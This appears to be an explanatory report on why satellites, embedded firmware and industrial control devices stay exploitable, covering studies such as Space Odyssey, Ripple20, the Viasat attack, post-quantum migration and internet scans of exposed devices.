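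*Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) matched a database of ransomware attacks on US hospitals with claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week of an attack, and deaths rose by 34–38% among patients already in hospital when it began (main results reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients*, 2026). Looking at this group is sensible because a hospital under attack may turn away some new patients, which would change how ill those it admits are on average.

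In absolute terms, deaths rose from about three to about four in 100 Medicare inpatients, according to SecureWorld (2024), which reported earlier results from the same research. The researchers estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. These figures cover attacks on whole hospitals, so they don't show how many of the deaths involved old medical devices.

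Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in deaths after WannaCry, but they looked only at emergency departments, where an average trust had about 0.3 deaths a day. Their margin of error was about 0.1 deaths a day, so they could have missed an increase of up to a third. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, a study mainly about shared patient records, did find an association between WannaCry's impact and higher hospital mortality in 2017. This is weak evidence that the attack caused deaths, since the hospitals it hit may already have differed from others, and a week of disruption is unlikely to explain a difference over a year.

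## What can be fixed on a satellite already in orbit?

Operators can replace much of a satellite's software by radio, but nobody can reach its hardware, and they may lose the whole craft if an update fails. The rest of a satellite service is on the ground, where owners can repair it much like other computers. The best-known attack on a satellite service also did its damage on the ground.

### The three parts of a satellite service

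A satellite broadband user's terminal consists of a dish and a modem. The terminal exchanges signals with the satellite, which relays them to and from a ground station, a site with large antennas and an internet connection. Operators also use ground stations to send the satellite commands and receive reports on its condition.

Engineers divide the spacecraft into a "bus" and a payload. The bus supplies power, points the craft and carries out commands. The payload does the mission's work, such as taking pictures or relaying signals. An intruder who controls the bus also controls the payload, but if the designers have separated the two well, an intruder who controls only the payload can't control the bus.

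The modem is the easiest part to fix, because its supplier can update it over the satellite link or post a new one. Staff can patch or replace the computers at a ground station, though they may have to avoid interrupting the service. On the spacecraft, operators can change only software and settings.

Traffic through some satellites can be encrypted without changing anything in orbit. Geostationary satellites stay above one point on the equator, about 36,000 km up. Most of them work as "bent pipes", which amplify the signals they receive and send them back down over a wide area (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Don't Look Up*). Customers can therefore encrypt and decrypt their signals with equipment on the ground.

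### What limits an update in orbit

A satellite in low orbit passes over a given ground station for only a few minutes at a time, and small satellites often have slow radios. The team behind ESTCube-1, Estonia's first satellite, told researchers that sending it new firmware took between several days and a week. The time needed is roughly

days = *S* / (*r* × *c* × *f*)

where *S* is the size of the software in bits, *r* is the radio's speed in bits per second, *c* is the number of seconds of contact per day, and *f* is the share of the link left over after routine traffic and repeated messages. A 750-kilobyte program is 6 million bits. At 9,600 bits per second, a typical speed for such radios, it would take just over ten minutes without interruption. With half an hour of contact a day and a tenth of the link free, it takes three and a half days.

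Using more ground stations increases contact time. A geostationary satellite is always in view of its ground station, so contact time is rarely the obstacle.

Memory is another limit. A cautious operator keeps the old software on board in case the new version fails, which requires room for both. Operators can send just the changed parts, but then they need to know exactly what is already on the satellite. Old or low-power processors may also be too slow for added encryption, or lack features that make programming mistakes harder to exploit.

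The strongest deterrent to patching is probably the risk of losing the satellite. If faulty software turns the solar panels away from the Sun, the battery may run flat, and some satellites can't restart after that. If it turns the antenna away from the Earth, the operators may be unable to send a correction. They also can't send an engineer with a backup copy, as they could to a factory.

Spare computers and emergency controls reduce the risk that an update will end the mission. ESTCube-1, for example, had a separate antenna for receiving a reset signal. Even so, leaving a minor flaw alone can be reasonable when the update is more likely than an attack to end the mission. No update can fix a flaw in the radio's circuits or in start-up code permanently stored in a chip.

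### What researchers found in three satellites

Satellite makers seldom let outsiders examine their firmware. Johannes Willbold and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum (2023) and other institutions obtained some after long negotiations, and published the results as *Space Odyssey*. They examined three satellites in low orbit:

- ESTCube-1, a ten-centimetre cube from the University of Tartu, which had retired in 2015.
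- OPS-SAT, a test satellite that the European Space Agency (ESA) launched in 2019 so that outsiders could run experiments on it.
- Flying Laptop, a larger satellite that the University of Stuttgart developed with Airbus and launched in 2017.

The team rebuilt ESTCube-1's main computer in a laboratory, simulated OPS-SAT's in software, and studied Flying Laptop's code without running it. It did not attack any satellite in orbit. It found 13 vulnerabilities, and showed on the rebuilt and simulated computers that an attacker could take full control of either satellite.

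The most serious weakness was poor protection for commands. ESTCube-1 did not protect them at all, so anyone with a suitable ground station could have commanded it during its working life. OPS-SAT's software could encrypt commands and check who sent them, but both functions were off on one of its radios. Flying Laptop encrypted its commands without verifying the sender, and its developers planned to add that check only on a later satellite.

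Some commands also let anyone who got past the radio's protection alter the satellite's memory or replace its firmware without a further check. The remaining flaws were mostly ordinary programming mistakes, such as failing to check the length of incoming data.

A software update could fix many of these problems. Operators could correct the programming mistakes, restrict the dangerous commands and, on OPS-SAT, probably enable the protection already in the code. ESTCube-1's homemade protocol would have needed a new version, as many industrial protocols do.

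It is unclear how many of the flaws were fixed in orbit. The ESTCube-1 team said it would correct its satellite's flaws in the next one, ESTCube-2. The teams behind OPS-SAT and Flying Laptop acknowledged the reports but gave no further details. ESA did fix separate vulnerabilities that another researcher had found in OPS-SAT's payload. A failed update to the experiments' computer would have been less dangerous than a failed update to the bus.

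Satellites also share components. Willbold's team found a flaw in a file-storage library last updated in 2014. More than 75 missions had used the product that contained it. Outsiders couldn't reach the flaw on OPS-SAT, and the team didn't test the other missions. In autumn 2026, CYSAT, a space security conference that also publishes news, reported that a flaw in one type of satellite radio put 28 missions at risk.

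### What satellite engineers said about protection

Willbold's team also surveyed 19 satellite professionals, who gave details of 17 satellites. Respondents said nine had measures to stop outsiders from taking control and three had none. For the other five, they didn't know or wouldn't say. They mentioned encryption in five answers and keeping the protocol secret in five, though secrecy has given makers of industrial controllers little protection. One engineer explained, "We focused on providing a functioning system instead of a secure one".

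The engineers tested their satellites mainly to see whether the software worked. Only two reported penetration testing, in which testers try to break in.

The paper concludes that most small satellites in low orbit, apart from those in large constellations, have no protection for their commands. That goes further than the survey can support, since respondents reported some protection in nine of the twelve definite answers. That number is lower if secrecy doesn't count as protection, but the answers don't show by how much. The team needed four months to collect even 19 responses.

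A later study of university satellites had similar results. In *Unencrypted Flying Objects*, McAmis, Haas and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight members of satellite clubs at American universities and examined the code of three projects. They found vulnerabilities in all three that an attacker on the ground could exploit. Student teams have small budgets and little security training, so these results may not apply to an expensive communications satellite.

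### Unencrypted traffic from geostationary satellites

Zhang and colleagues put a consumer satellite dish on the roof of a university building in San Diego and recorded signals without transmitting anything. In August 2024 they used a motor to point the dish at 39 geostationary satellites in turn, and recorded several minutes from each of 411 transponders, the satellites' onboard relays. They then wrote software to reconstruct internet traffic from the various formats in use. The equipment cost less than $800, according to the WIRED article *Satellites Are Leaking the World’s Secrets* (Greenberg and Burgess, 2025).

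Half of the links carried unencrypted internet traffic. The researchers could read private calls and text messages, companies' internal records, military tracking data, and repair orders from a large electricity company. In nine hours they saw the phone numbers of 2,711 T-Mobile users, along with one side of their calls and messages. Nearly all ordinary web browsing was safe because browsers and apps encrypt it themselves.

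The dish could receive traffic from only about 14% of the satellites in the frequency band it covered, and it mostly picked up signals meant for the western United States and Mexico, so the 50% figure isn't a worldwide estimate. Listening to a link is easier than controlling the equipment at the other end. But some of the traffic came from industrial control systems, and Greenberg and Burgess report that some owners feared a sophisticated attacker could disable their systems or send them false messages.

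The researchers began warning those affected in December 2024, and the responses varied:

| Organisation | Response |
|---|---|
| T-Mobile | Encrypted its links within weeks; a new scan confirmed it |
| Walmart's Mexican subsidiary | Encrypted its links; a new scan confirmed it |
| KPU, an Alaskan telecoms company | Fixed its own link, confirmed by a new scan, and worked with customers on theirs |
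| AT&T | Said it promptly fixed a vendor's mistake in Mexico |
| Santander Mexico | Said no customer data was at risk, but strengthened its protection |
| Panasonic Avionics | Welcomed the findings but disputed how the study presented its position |
| Banorte, a Mexican bank | Denied that its customers' information was exposed |
| Telmex, a Mexican telecoms company | Did not answer WIRED |

Some owners of critical infrastructure in the United States had not encrypted their satellite links by October 2025. According to the project's website, *Eavesdropping on Internal Networks via Unencrypted Satellites*, no single party is responsible for encrypting these links. A satellite's owner may lease capacity to a network provider, which sells a connection to a company that assumes someone else has encrypted it.

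Encryption can also require extra licence fees, and Panasonic told the researchers that encrypting a link could reduce its capacity by 20–30%. Some emergency services deliberately left encryption off for reliability. In other cases, a configuration mistake or software update had turned it off, and the connection kept working with no sign of a problem. T-Mobile's quick repair suggests that many links remain unprotected because of cost and unclear responsibility rather than because the satellites are too old.

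### The Viasat attack, 2022

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, an attacker disabled tens of thousands of modems that used the KA-SAT broadband satellite. *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), published by the satellite's owner, Viasat, reports that several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost service. US and EU officials cited by The Record said the attack was meant to disrupt Ukrainian government and military communications. It also interfered with 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

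The attacker used a badly configured remote-access system on the ground to get into the network that managed the service. From there, the attacker sent the modems genuine management commands that erased data the modems needed to connect. At the same time, a flood of traffic from other modems made it harder for customers to stay online.

Viasat says it found no evidence that the attack affected the satellite. Aerospace America reports that a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University and an independent researcher agreed with the company that the attacker had entered through the remote-access system.

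In this case the attacker got in through a misconfigured computer on the ground, and correcting its settings would have prevented that. The attacker didn't need to touch the spacecraft or use an unpatchable flaw, though people often assume the spacecraft is the weak part of a satellite service because nobody can go and repair it. Management systems on the ground also give an attacker more reach, since one set of commands can go to every modem in a region.

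The damage was reversible because it was on the ground. A factory reset could restore the modems, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March to speed up the recovery. An attacker who drained a satellite's battery or used up its fuel could end the service permanently. Willbold's team also warns that someone who took over a satellite that has thrusters could try to crash it into another, which would scatter debris that might cause further collisions.

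A single attack doesn't show which part attackers usually target. Poirier (2026), in *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*, counted 407 cyber operations from open sources, including criminals' forums and messaging channels. The total covers the whole space sector, so it is weak evidence of how often attackers target spacecraft themselves.

### New rules, and how little is public

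New rules will mainly help satellites that haven't launched yet. In 2026 the engineering body IEEE approved a standard for designing secure satellites, but a design standard can't add memory or a new radio to a satellite already in orbit. *The Satellite Encryption Gap*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that space systems will lack modern defences unless their designers include them before launch.

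The European Union is considering a Space Act that would set cybersecurity requirements. CYSAT reported on 9 November 2026 that the proposal had stalled, but ten days later The Brussels Times reported that a European Parliament committee had backed it (*MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years*, 2026). The committee also wants a network for sharing information about threats.

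Outsiders still know very little about the software on military satellites and older commercial ones. Willbold (2026) writes in a thesis that research on space security has been slow and focused on telecommunications. The code that outsiders can study comes mostly from universities and small satellites, as the projects listed in *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems* (2026) illustrate. Willbold's team chose not to start with a large geostationary satellite because its complexity would have made it extremely hard to study.

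Military operators publish even less. *NRO Official Details New Cyber Office With $250M Budget* (Waterman, 2026) describes a new security office at the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates American spy satellites. The office's $250 million budget suggests the agency takes the threat seriously, but there is no public count of how many of its satellites, or of older commercial ones, have flaws that an update could fix.

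## Why does embedded firmware outlive its support?

Embedded firmware, the software inside devices such as routers, cameras and infusion pumps, outlives its support because the devices keep working after the companies that supply their software have moved on to newer products. Most devices contain code from several companies, and a fix usually has to pass through each of them before it reaches the owner. Chips also hold some start-up code and cryptographic keys that nobody can change after manufacture.

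### Where a device's firmware comes from

Suppose a company sells a network camera that watches the gate of a waterworks. The company probably wrote only a small part of the firmware. The chip maker supplied the start-up code, an operating system such as Linux, and the drivers for the image sensor and the radio. Another company supplied the library that handles internet traffic. The camera company added the login page and the settings. Some brands add little more than a logo, because a contract manufacturer designs the whole camera and sells it under several names.

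If someone finds a vulnerability in the network library, the library's maker writes a patch and sends it to its customers, who are mostly other manufacturers. The chip maker adds the corrected library to the chip's software kit. The camera company rebuilds its firmware with the new kit, checks that the camera still works, and publishes the result. Someone at the waterworks then has to hear about the new version and install it. Real chains can be longer. *How Embedded TCP/IP Stacks Breed Critical Vulnerabilities* (dos Santos, 2020) also places system integrators and resellers between the device maker and the user.

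A fix can get stuck at any of these links. If there are five links and each passes on 80% of fixes, about a third reach the device (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If each link takes two months, those fixes take ten months to arrive. The failures are probably concentrated in certain brands, since a brand that ignores one fix is likely to ignore the next, so some cameras would get nearly every fix and others none.

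Chip makers typically maintain a chip's software kit for a few years, then move their engineers to newer chips. The kit's drivers may work only with an old version of Linux, so a camera company that uses the chip can't update the operating system without rewriting them, and it may not have their source code. The company also has little reason to fund this work, because customers pay once for the camera and nothing for updates.

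Companies higher up the supply chain sometimes can't do much about vulnerable firmware. TechSpot's *Researchers found 33 critical security flaws affecting millions of IoT devices* mentions a simple backdoor in surveillance equipment built on HiSilicon chips. HiSilicon's parent company, Huawei, has little control over the firmware that other companies put on those chips.

Volunteers maintain replacement firmware, such as OpenWrt, for some popular routers. An owner can use it to bypass the chain, but only if the volunteers support that model and the device accepts firmware its maker hasn't signed.

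### Ripple20

In 2019 the security company JSOF found 19 vulnerabilities in a network library that the software company Treck had first released in 1997. JSOF published them in 2020 under the name Ripple20. SC Media reported that four were critical and that virtually every major industry used affected devices. BGD e-GOV CIRT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Treck TCP/IP stack software*, a notice from Bangladesh's government response team, puts the number of affected devices in the hundreds of millions. This can only be a rough estimate, because nobody had a full list of the products that contained the library.

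Treck released a corrected version, but many of the companies that needed it were hard to identify. NetSec.news' *Ripple20* lists HP, Intel, Schneider Electric, Rockwell Automation and the medical equipment makers Baxter and B. Braun among the companies with confirmed vulnerable products, and estimates that around 50 companies might have to update their products. Forescout looked for traces of the library in network traffic and identified close to 30 vendors that might be affected.

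Tenable's *Ripple20* reports that manufacturers had configured the vulnerable library in different ways, so researchers needed a different method to confirm the flaws in each device. Tenable also warned that some of the manufacturers might no longer be in business.

Forescout's *Concluding Project Memoria*, from late 2021, has the most complete count of manufacturers' responses. It covers Ripple20 and 78 similar vulnerabilities in 13 other network libraries.

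| Manufacturers' public response | Number |
|---|---|
| Possibly affected | 422 |
| Issued a public advisory | 81 |
| – not affected | 41 |
| – still investigating | 4 |
| – affected | 36 |
| Affected, and had published patches | 23 |
| Affected, and still working on patches | 3 |
| Affected, and would not provide patches | 10 |

Forescout concludes that only 5.5% of potentially affected vendors (23 of 422) had patched the vulnerabilities. That figure probably understates the response, since many of the 422 may never have used the libraries. More than half of the vendors that gave a definite answer said they weren't affected. Of the 36 that confirmed a problem, 64% had published patches, but that rate is likely too high for all affected vendors, because companies that answer publicly are probably more diligent than those that don't.

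Publishing a patch also doesn't mean that it gets installed. There seems to be no public count of how many Ripple20 devices received a fix. In the networks it monitors, Forescout found about 250,000 devices affected by at least one of the 97 vulnerabilities. Printers made up 34% of these devices and infusion pumps 4%. Healthcare organisations had almost 500 affected devices each on average.

Even a diligent device maker can miss a fix if the owner of a software library it uses doesn't announce it. Researchers found a flaw in the IPnet library in 2016, and its owner, Wind River, fixed it without giving it a number in the public list of vulnerabilities. Forescout rediscovered the flaw in 2020 and spent months persuading Wind River to assign one. Manufacturers then issued warnings about industrial controllers, infusion pumps and gas turbines that still contained the flaw. The patch had existed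 for about five years, but companies further down the supply chain hadn't known they needed it.

In October 2024 the University of Washington was still advising staff to have vendors confirm that new equipment, such as heating controls and door locks, didn't contain any of these libraries. A buyer could therefore get a vulnerable device years after the library's maker had fixed the known flaw.

### Unsupported routers and other edge devices

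An edge device, such as a home router or a company's firewall, sits between a private network and the internet. Attackers can usually reach it from anywhere, and an attacker who takes it over may be able to enter the network behind it.

In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were infecting routers that manufacturers no longer supported and selling access to other criminals who wanted to hide where their traffic came from. That August it warned that hackers from Russia's security service had exploited a flaw in old Cisco network equipment and collected configuration files from thousands of devices in US critical infrastructure. Cisco had patched the flaw in 2018. In February 2026 CISA ordered US federal agencies to remove unsupported edge devices from their networks.

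An owner may not know that a device has a flaw, because makers' warnings often leave out affected models. Tay, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*, ran 54 published exploits from 2010 to 2025 on software simulations of 566 router and camera models from eight brands, using 3,569 firmware versions. They found 467 pairs of a model and an exploit that worked on it. In 422 of these, no public disclosure had listed that model as affected.

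For 181 of the unlisted models, even the newest firmware was vulnerable. A search engine for connected devices showed more than 1.04 million devices of these models on the public internet. The search identified the model but didn't test each device, so the vulnerable function may have been turned off or unreachable on some of them. But the researchers tried only 54 exploits, and only on firmware they could obtain and simulate, so they regard their results as a lower bound.

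Tay and colleagues followed one Netgear flaw from 2017 in detail, and linked 15 models to it:

- One model received a patch.
- Netgear confirmed that six more were vulnerable but didn't patch them, because they had passed their end of support.
- Nobody had reported another five, which the researchers found to be vulnerable.
- Netgear said that two others weren't vulnerable and that the last one didn't exist.

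At least eleven vulnerable models never received a patch. Publishing the flaw helped owners of the one patched model and warned owners of the six unsupported models to replace them. Owners of the five unreported models got no warning, although attackers could try the published exploit on their devices too.

This is an argument for more complete warnings, and Tay and colleagues are careful not to argue for keeping vulnerabilities secret. A manufacturer could test its unsupported models and list the vulnerable ones without patching them, which would cost much less than writing and supporting new firmware.

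### Start-up code in read-only memory

When a device turns on, its processor needs initial instructions before it can load anything else. Many chips store these in read-only memory. The factory sets each bit permanently in the pattern of the chip's circuits, so changing a bit would mean making a new chip.

Designers deliberately make some firmware impossible to rewrite. This code is often the device's root of trust, and an intruder who could rewrite it could turn off the checks on the rest of the firmware. But the manufacturer can't rewrite it to fix mistakes either. Some chips reserve a little memory for later corrections, but a correction can't fix steps that run before the chip loads it.

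In 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the start-up code of every iPhone model launched from 2011 to 2017. Someone holding one of these phones could use the flaw to run software that Apple had not approved. Apple could strengthen the software that loaded later, but it couldn't correct the start-up code in phones it had already sold, so a full fix required a phone with a newer chip.

The attack required a cable connection to the phone, and its effects ended when the phone restarted. The flaw, like the one in the Siemens controllers, was permanent but fairly hard to exploit. The same kind of mistake would matter more in a device left unattended in public, such as a roadside control box.

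### Cryptography set at the factory

Manufacturers often use a signature algorithm to sign new firmware with a private key, and each device uses the same algorithm to check the signature with a matching public key. If the algorithm or the public key is fixed in the chip, the device can't switch to a new signature standard.

If researchers discover how to forge signatures made with an old algorithm, a device that supports only that algorithm can no longer distinguish the manufacturer's firmware from an attacker's. The manufacturer can't fix this by switching to a better algorithm, because the device would reject the new signatures and receive no more updates. The same problem arises if a thief steals the private key and the device has no way to replace the matching public key.

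Other devices store their algorithms in ordinary firmware but lack the memory or processing power for a replacement. This may be one reason so few connected medical devices can support post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

A plant might buy a controller in 2026 and keep it for fifteen years. If attackers learn to forge its firmware signatures in 2035, the controller will spend its last six years unable to tell genuine firmware from forged. Replacing it before 2035 would prevent that harm, but wouldn't protect the encrypted messages it had already sent, because an attacker can record messages when they are sent and decrypt them years later.

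New weaknesses in cryptography make little difference to the many industrial controllers that accept unsigned commands, because an attacker can send them commands without forging a signature.

### The December 2026 warnings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and pose no immediate threat to the public. The findings don't affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies had already informed the US government and are withholding their methods.

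They named no algorithm, so readers cannot tell from the statement which devices are affected or how badly. Unlike programming mistakes such as those in Ripple20, a weakness in an algorithm's mathematics remains even when the code is correct. Manufacturers generally have to change the algorithm, or at least use longer keys.

Three days earlier, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had said in a joint statement that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. They still asked industry to upgrade quickly. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but advised "a measured approach" for most users, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA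 urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

The announcements caused some confusion at first because Anthropic had published separate research a few days earlier on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that it wasn't clear whether the agencies meant this research. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said the newly announced weaknesses are unrelated to it. NIST (2026) assessed the lattice results and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

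Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. They spoke before the companies' statement, but their view is compatible with it because a mathematical weakness can make an attack easier and still leave it far too slow to use.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. A hospital or water utility with fifteen-year-old devices will rarely be able to move that fast.

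### Moving long-lived devices to new standards

NSA (2026) gives the most specific official guidance for such devices. It warns that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust "may be difficult or impossible to update after acquisition", and tells buyers to prioritize them. New equipment should have enough spare memory and processing power for future algorithms. Owners of existing equipment should list where it relies on cryptography and plan the transition, which may mean replacing hardware.

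*Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) lists all six steps of the advisory. The last is to triage systems that can't be upgraded and monitor for any weak cryptography that remains. Matishak and Martin report that, as a stopgap, the guidance suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. This only helps if the device can accept a longer key.

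The guidance mainly covers US national security systems, where new purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Press accounts differ on the deadline for the rest of the federal government under a June 2026 executive order. Otto reports that the order moved the deadline from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin report that agencies have until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Either way, some equipment bought today will still be running when the deadline arrives.

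Most organisations seem to have barely started moving to post-quantum cryptography. A security executive told gHale that 95% of the certificates used by their company's customers were still 2,048-bit RSA and none were post-quantum. Owners can usually replace certificates on ordinary servers without buying new machines. Keenan Skelly, head of Divergent Labs, was more worried about routers, firewalls and badge readers whose cryptography was set at the factory: "You can't patch your way to post-quantum on that gear."

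A device with a post-quantum algorithm fixed in the chip could have the same problem. According to Otto, Anthropic said its lattice research had left it "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of two new standards over the long run. A manufacturer can reduce this risk by building in two algorithms that rely on different mathematics and requiring new firmware to carry a signature from each, so that an attacker would have to forge both. This takes extra memory and slows start-up a little, and a buyer has to ask for it before the manufacturer makes the chip.

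## How much of critical infrastructure stays exploitable?

Nobody knows how much of critical infrastructure stays exploitable, because no one has counted the computers that run water, power, transport and industry. Internet scans show more than 100,000 industrial devices reachable by anyone online, and about a quarter of the 2025 security advisories for such equipment offered no patch or other protection. Without a total count, these figures can't show what share of critical infrastructure is exploitable, and scans also miss equipment inside private networks.

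Even national totals of installed industrial devices are hard to find. The security company Bitsight scans the internet for industrial equipment every month. Its *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) compared countries' exposure relative to their size, using industrial energy consumption to measure size for lack of suitable device totals. The United Kingdom has about 2,600 exposed addresses and Portugal 1,100, but Portugal has about four times as many for each unit of energy its industry uses. This measure helps to rank countries, but it can't show what share of either country's equipment is exposed.

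### From installed devices to dangerous ones

People often confuse five quantities:

- devices installed;
- devices with a known flaw;
- devices with a known flaw and no usable fix;
- devices of that kind that an attacker can reach;
- reachable devices of that kind whose misuse would cause serious physical harm.

Each quantity is part of the one before it, so the last is a product of shares:

dangerous devices = *N* × *f* × *u* × *r* × *h*

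Here *N* is the number of devices installed and *f* is the share with a known flaw. Of the flawed devices, *u* is the share without a usable fix. Of those, an attacker can reach a share *r*, and misuse of a share *h* of the reachable ones would cause serious harm. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Quantity | Share of the row above | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | – | 10,000,000 |
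| With a known flaw | 60% | 6,000,000 |
| Without a usable fix | 50% | 3,000,000 |
| Reachable from the internet | 1% | 30,000 |
| Able to cause serious harm | 5% | 1,500 |

Changing one share changes the answer in proportion:

| Change to the invented example | Dangerous devices |
|---|---|
| None | 1,500 |
| Better repair halves the share without a usable fix | 750 |
| Attackers can reach 10% of devices instead of 1% | 15,000 |
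| Both of these | 7,500 |
| Only 1% of the reachable devices could cause serious harm | 300 |

Small uncertainties also compound. If each of the four shares could range from half to one and a half times its value in the example, the answer could range from about 90 to about 7,600.

Multiplying shares from separate studies is also risky, because each share in the formula should be measured among the devices left at that step, and few studies do this. Perhaps 5% of all controllers could cause serious harm, but the share could be lower among those on the public internet, which may mostly run heating in office buildings.

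### Counting devices on the public internet

Search engines such as Shodan and Censys send short messages to addresses across the internet and record the replies, so researchers can look for industrial equipment without contacting it themselves. In *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, Rodda and Mavroudis (2025) searched Shodan for 15 protocols used in industry, buildings and shipping, and found 68,243 devices. They mostly had to search by each protocol's usual port, the numbered channel on which a machine listens for messages, so they could easily have missed equipment that used a different one.

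Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025), in *All that Glitters is not Gold*, used Censys records covering every port and counted only addresses that had completed a proper exchange in one of 17 industrial protocols. They found about 140,000 such addresses in April 2024 and 150,000 in January 2025. A search for any address with one of the usual ports open returned about 23 times as many, but the extra ones weren't industrial control systems.

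Some of the remaining addresses belong to honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract and study attackers. Mladenov and colleagues looked for signs such as a serial number that comes with well-known decoy software, an address in a data centre, or more than 30 open ports. They classified 15% of the addresses as likely decoys in April 2024 and 25% in January 2025. Based on these rounded figures, the total including decoys grew by about 10,000, while the number of likely real devices fell from about 120,000 to 112,000.

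The method correctly identified two decoys the team had set up as a test. A large energy company in Northern Europe also confirmed that one device the team had classed as real was genuine and had been exposed by accident. But the method could misclassify a careful decoy on an ordinary business network as real, or a real controller connected through a data centre as a decoy. Rodda and Mavroudis relied on Shodan's decoy labels, which mainly catch well-known decoy software, so their total probably includes more decoys than the labels show.

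A device can also be counted more than once if it uses several protocols. Adding up the likely real devices for each protocol in April 2024 gives about 128,000, which is 7% more than the number of separate addresses. For 2025, Umbelino counted about 180,000 addresses a month on 15 protocols. Many industrial devices change address often, so a monthly count can include the same controller more than once. Several devices may also share an address, which would make the count too low.

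Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports an average of about 134,000 exposed hosts in early 2026, up roughly 4% from 2024. A host is a machine at an internet address, and may be a computer running industrial software rather than a controller. More than 40,000 of these hosts are in the United States. In a preview of the report, Censys (2026) noted on 27 August that it had removed some hosts from its count because they were probably not real industrial devices. eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (2026) used the earlier figures and put Asia's share at 27%, but the corrected share is 25%.

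These counts are hard to check with the owners because about 70% of the hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, where the registered name is usually the telecoms company's. Mladenov and colleagues contacted four industrial plants in Germany, but after 90 days none had replied and the devices were still online.

Palo Alto Networks' *OT Leaders Share Unique Insights on the Industrial Risk Landscape* (2026) reports the largest figure, 19.6 million exposed "OT-related systems" in 2024, at about 1.77 million addresses, or about eleven systems per address. The figure combines devices with services, so a single machine could be counted several times, and the total can't be compared directly with the others.

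| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rodda and Mavroudis | Devices on 15 protocols, found through Shodan | 68,243 |
| Mladenov and colleagues | Addresses that completed an industrial exchange, January 2025 | About 150,000, a quarter of them likely decoys |
| Censys | Hosts running industrial services, early 2026 | About 134,000 |
| Umbelino | Addresses per month on 15 protocols, 2025 | About 180,000 |
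| Palo Alto Networks | Devices and services, 2024 | 19.6 million |

Censys, Bitsight and Palo Alto Networks all sell products for finding or protecting exposed systems, so they benefit from reporting large numbers. It is reassuring that Censys lowered its own count. The university team reached a similar total, but it used Censys's data, so its result isn't independent confirmation.

### Devices that scans can't see

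A controller behind a firewall doesn't show up in an internet scan, but an attacker may still reach it by breaking into the company's office network first. Dragos (2026), which sells monitoring for industrial networks, told manufacturers in a briefing that 73% of vulnerabilities were in equipment deep inside industrial networks and 22% were in equipment bordering the office network.

Dragos' *Launched* (2026) reports that 81% of the company's assessments found poor separation between office and industrial networks. This suggests that *r* could be many times higher for an attacker already inside the office network than for one on the public internet, though there seems to be no public estimate of how much higher. Dragos' customers aren't a random sample of industry, and poor separation doesn't mean that every controller is reachable.

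### Which devices could cause serious harm

Exposed equipment varies widely in importance. In 2024, Censys' *Research Report* found more than 40,000 exposed industrial devices in the United States, over half of which used building-control protocols. Excluding devices that used known building protocols left 18,000 that were more likely to control industrial systems. Some of these 18,000 would do little damage if they stopped, while a few of the excluded building controllers may run the cooling in a hospital or laboratory.

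A scan rarely shows what a device is connected to. Only about a fifth of the devices that Rodda and Mavroudis found on Modbus, the most common protocol, gave any information about their maker or model. Even a full model number doesn't show whether a controller runs a garden fountain or a town's water supply.

Attacks on small sites can still affect the public. On 30 July 2026 CISA warned that attackers were targeting internet-exposed PLCs at water and wastewater systems. According to Censys, the attackers disconnected controllers and locked operators out of them, which led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency reported incidents in at least seven states.

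The formula also treats devices one at a time, which can hide the harm from attacking many at once. Umbelino gives the example of a contractor who installs identical controllers with the same password at twenty sites, so an attacker who gets into one can get into all of them. Rodda and Mavroudis raise a similar concern about solar power controllers, since switching off thousands together might affect a power grid, even though switching off one hardly would.

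### Flaws without fixes

Dragos (2026) found that 26% of the advisories it reviewed in 2025 contained no patch or mitigation from the vendor. The share with no patch is probably higher, because some of the other advisories may have offered only a mitigation, such as advice to block a type of traffic, which reduces the risk without removing the flaw.

The 26% figure counts advisories, so it doesn't measure the share of devices that are unpatchable. One advisory may cover a product with a million units in use and another a product with fifty. A vendor may also publish a patch later, or publish one that few owners install. Dragos has a commercial interest, since it supplies its own mitigations to customers when vendors don't, as it did for 52% of advisories.

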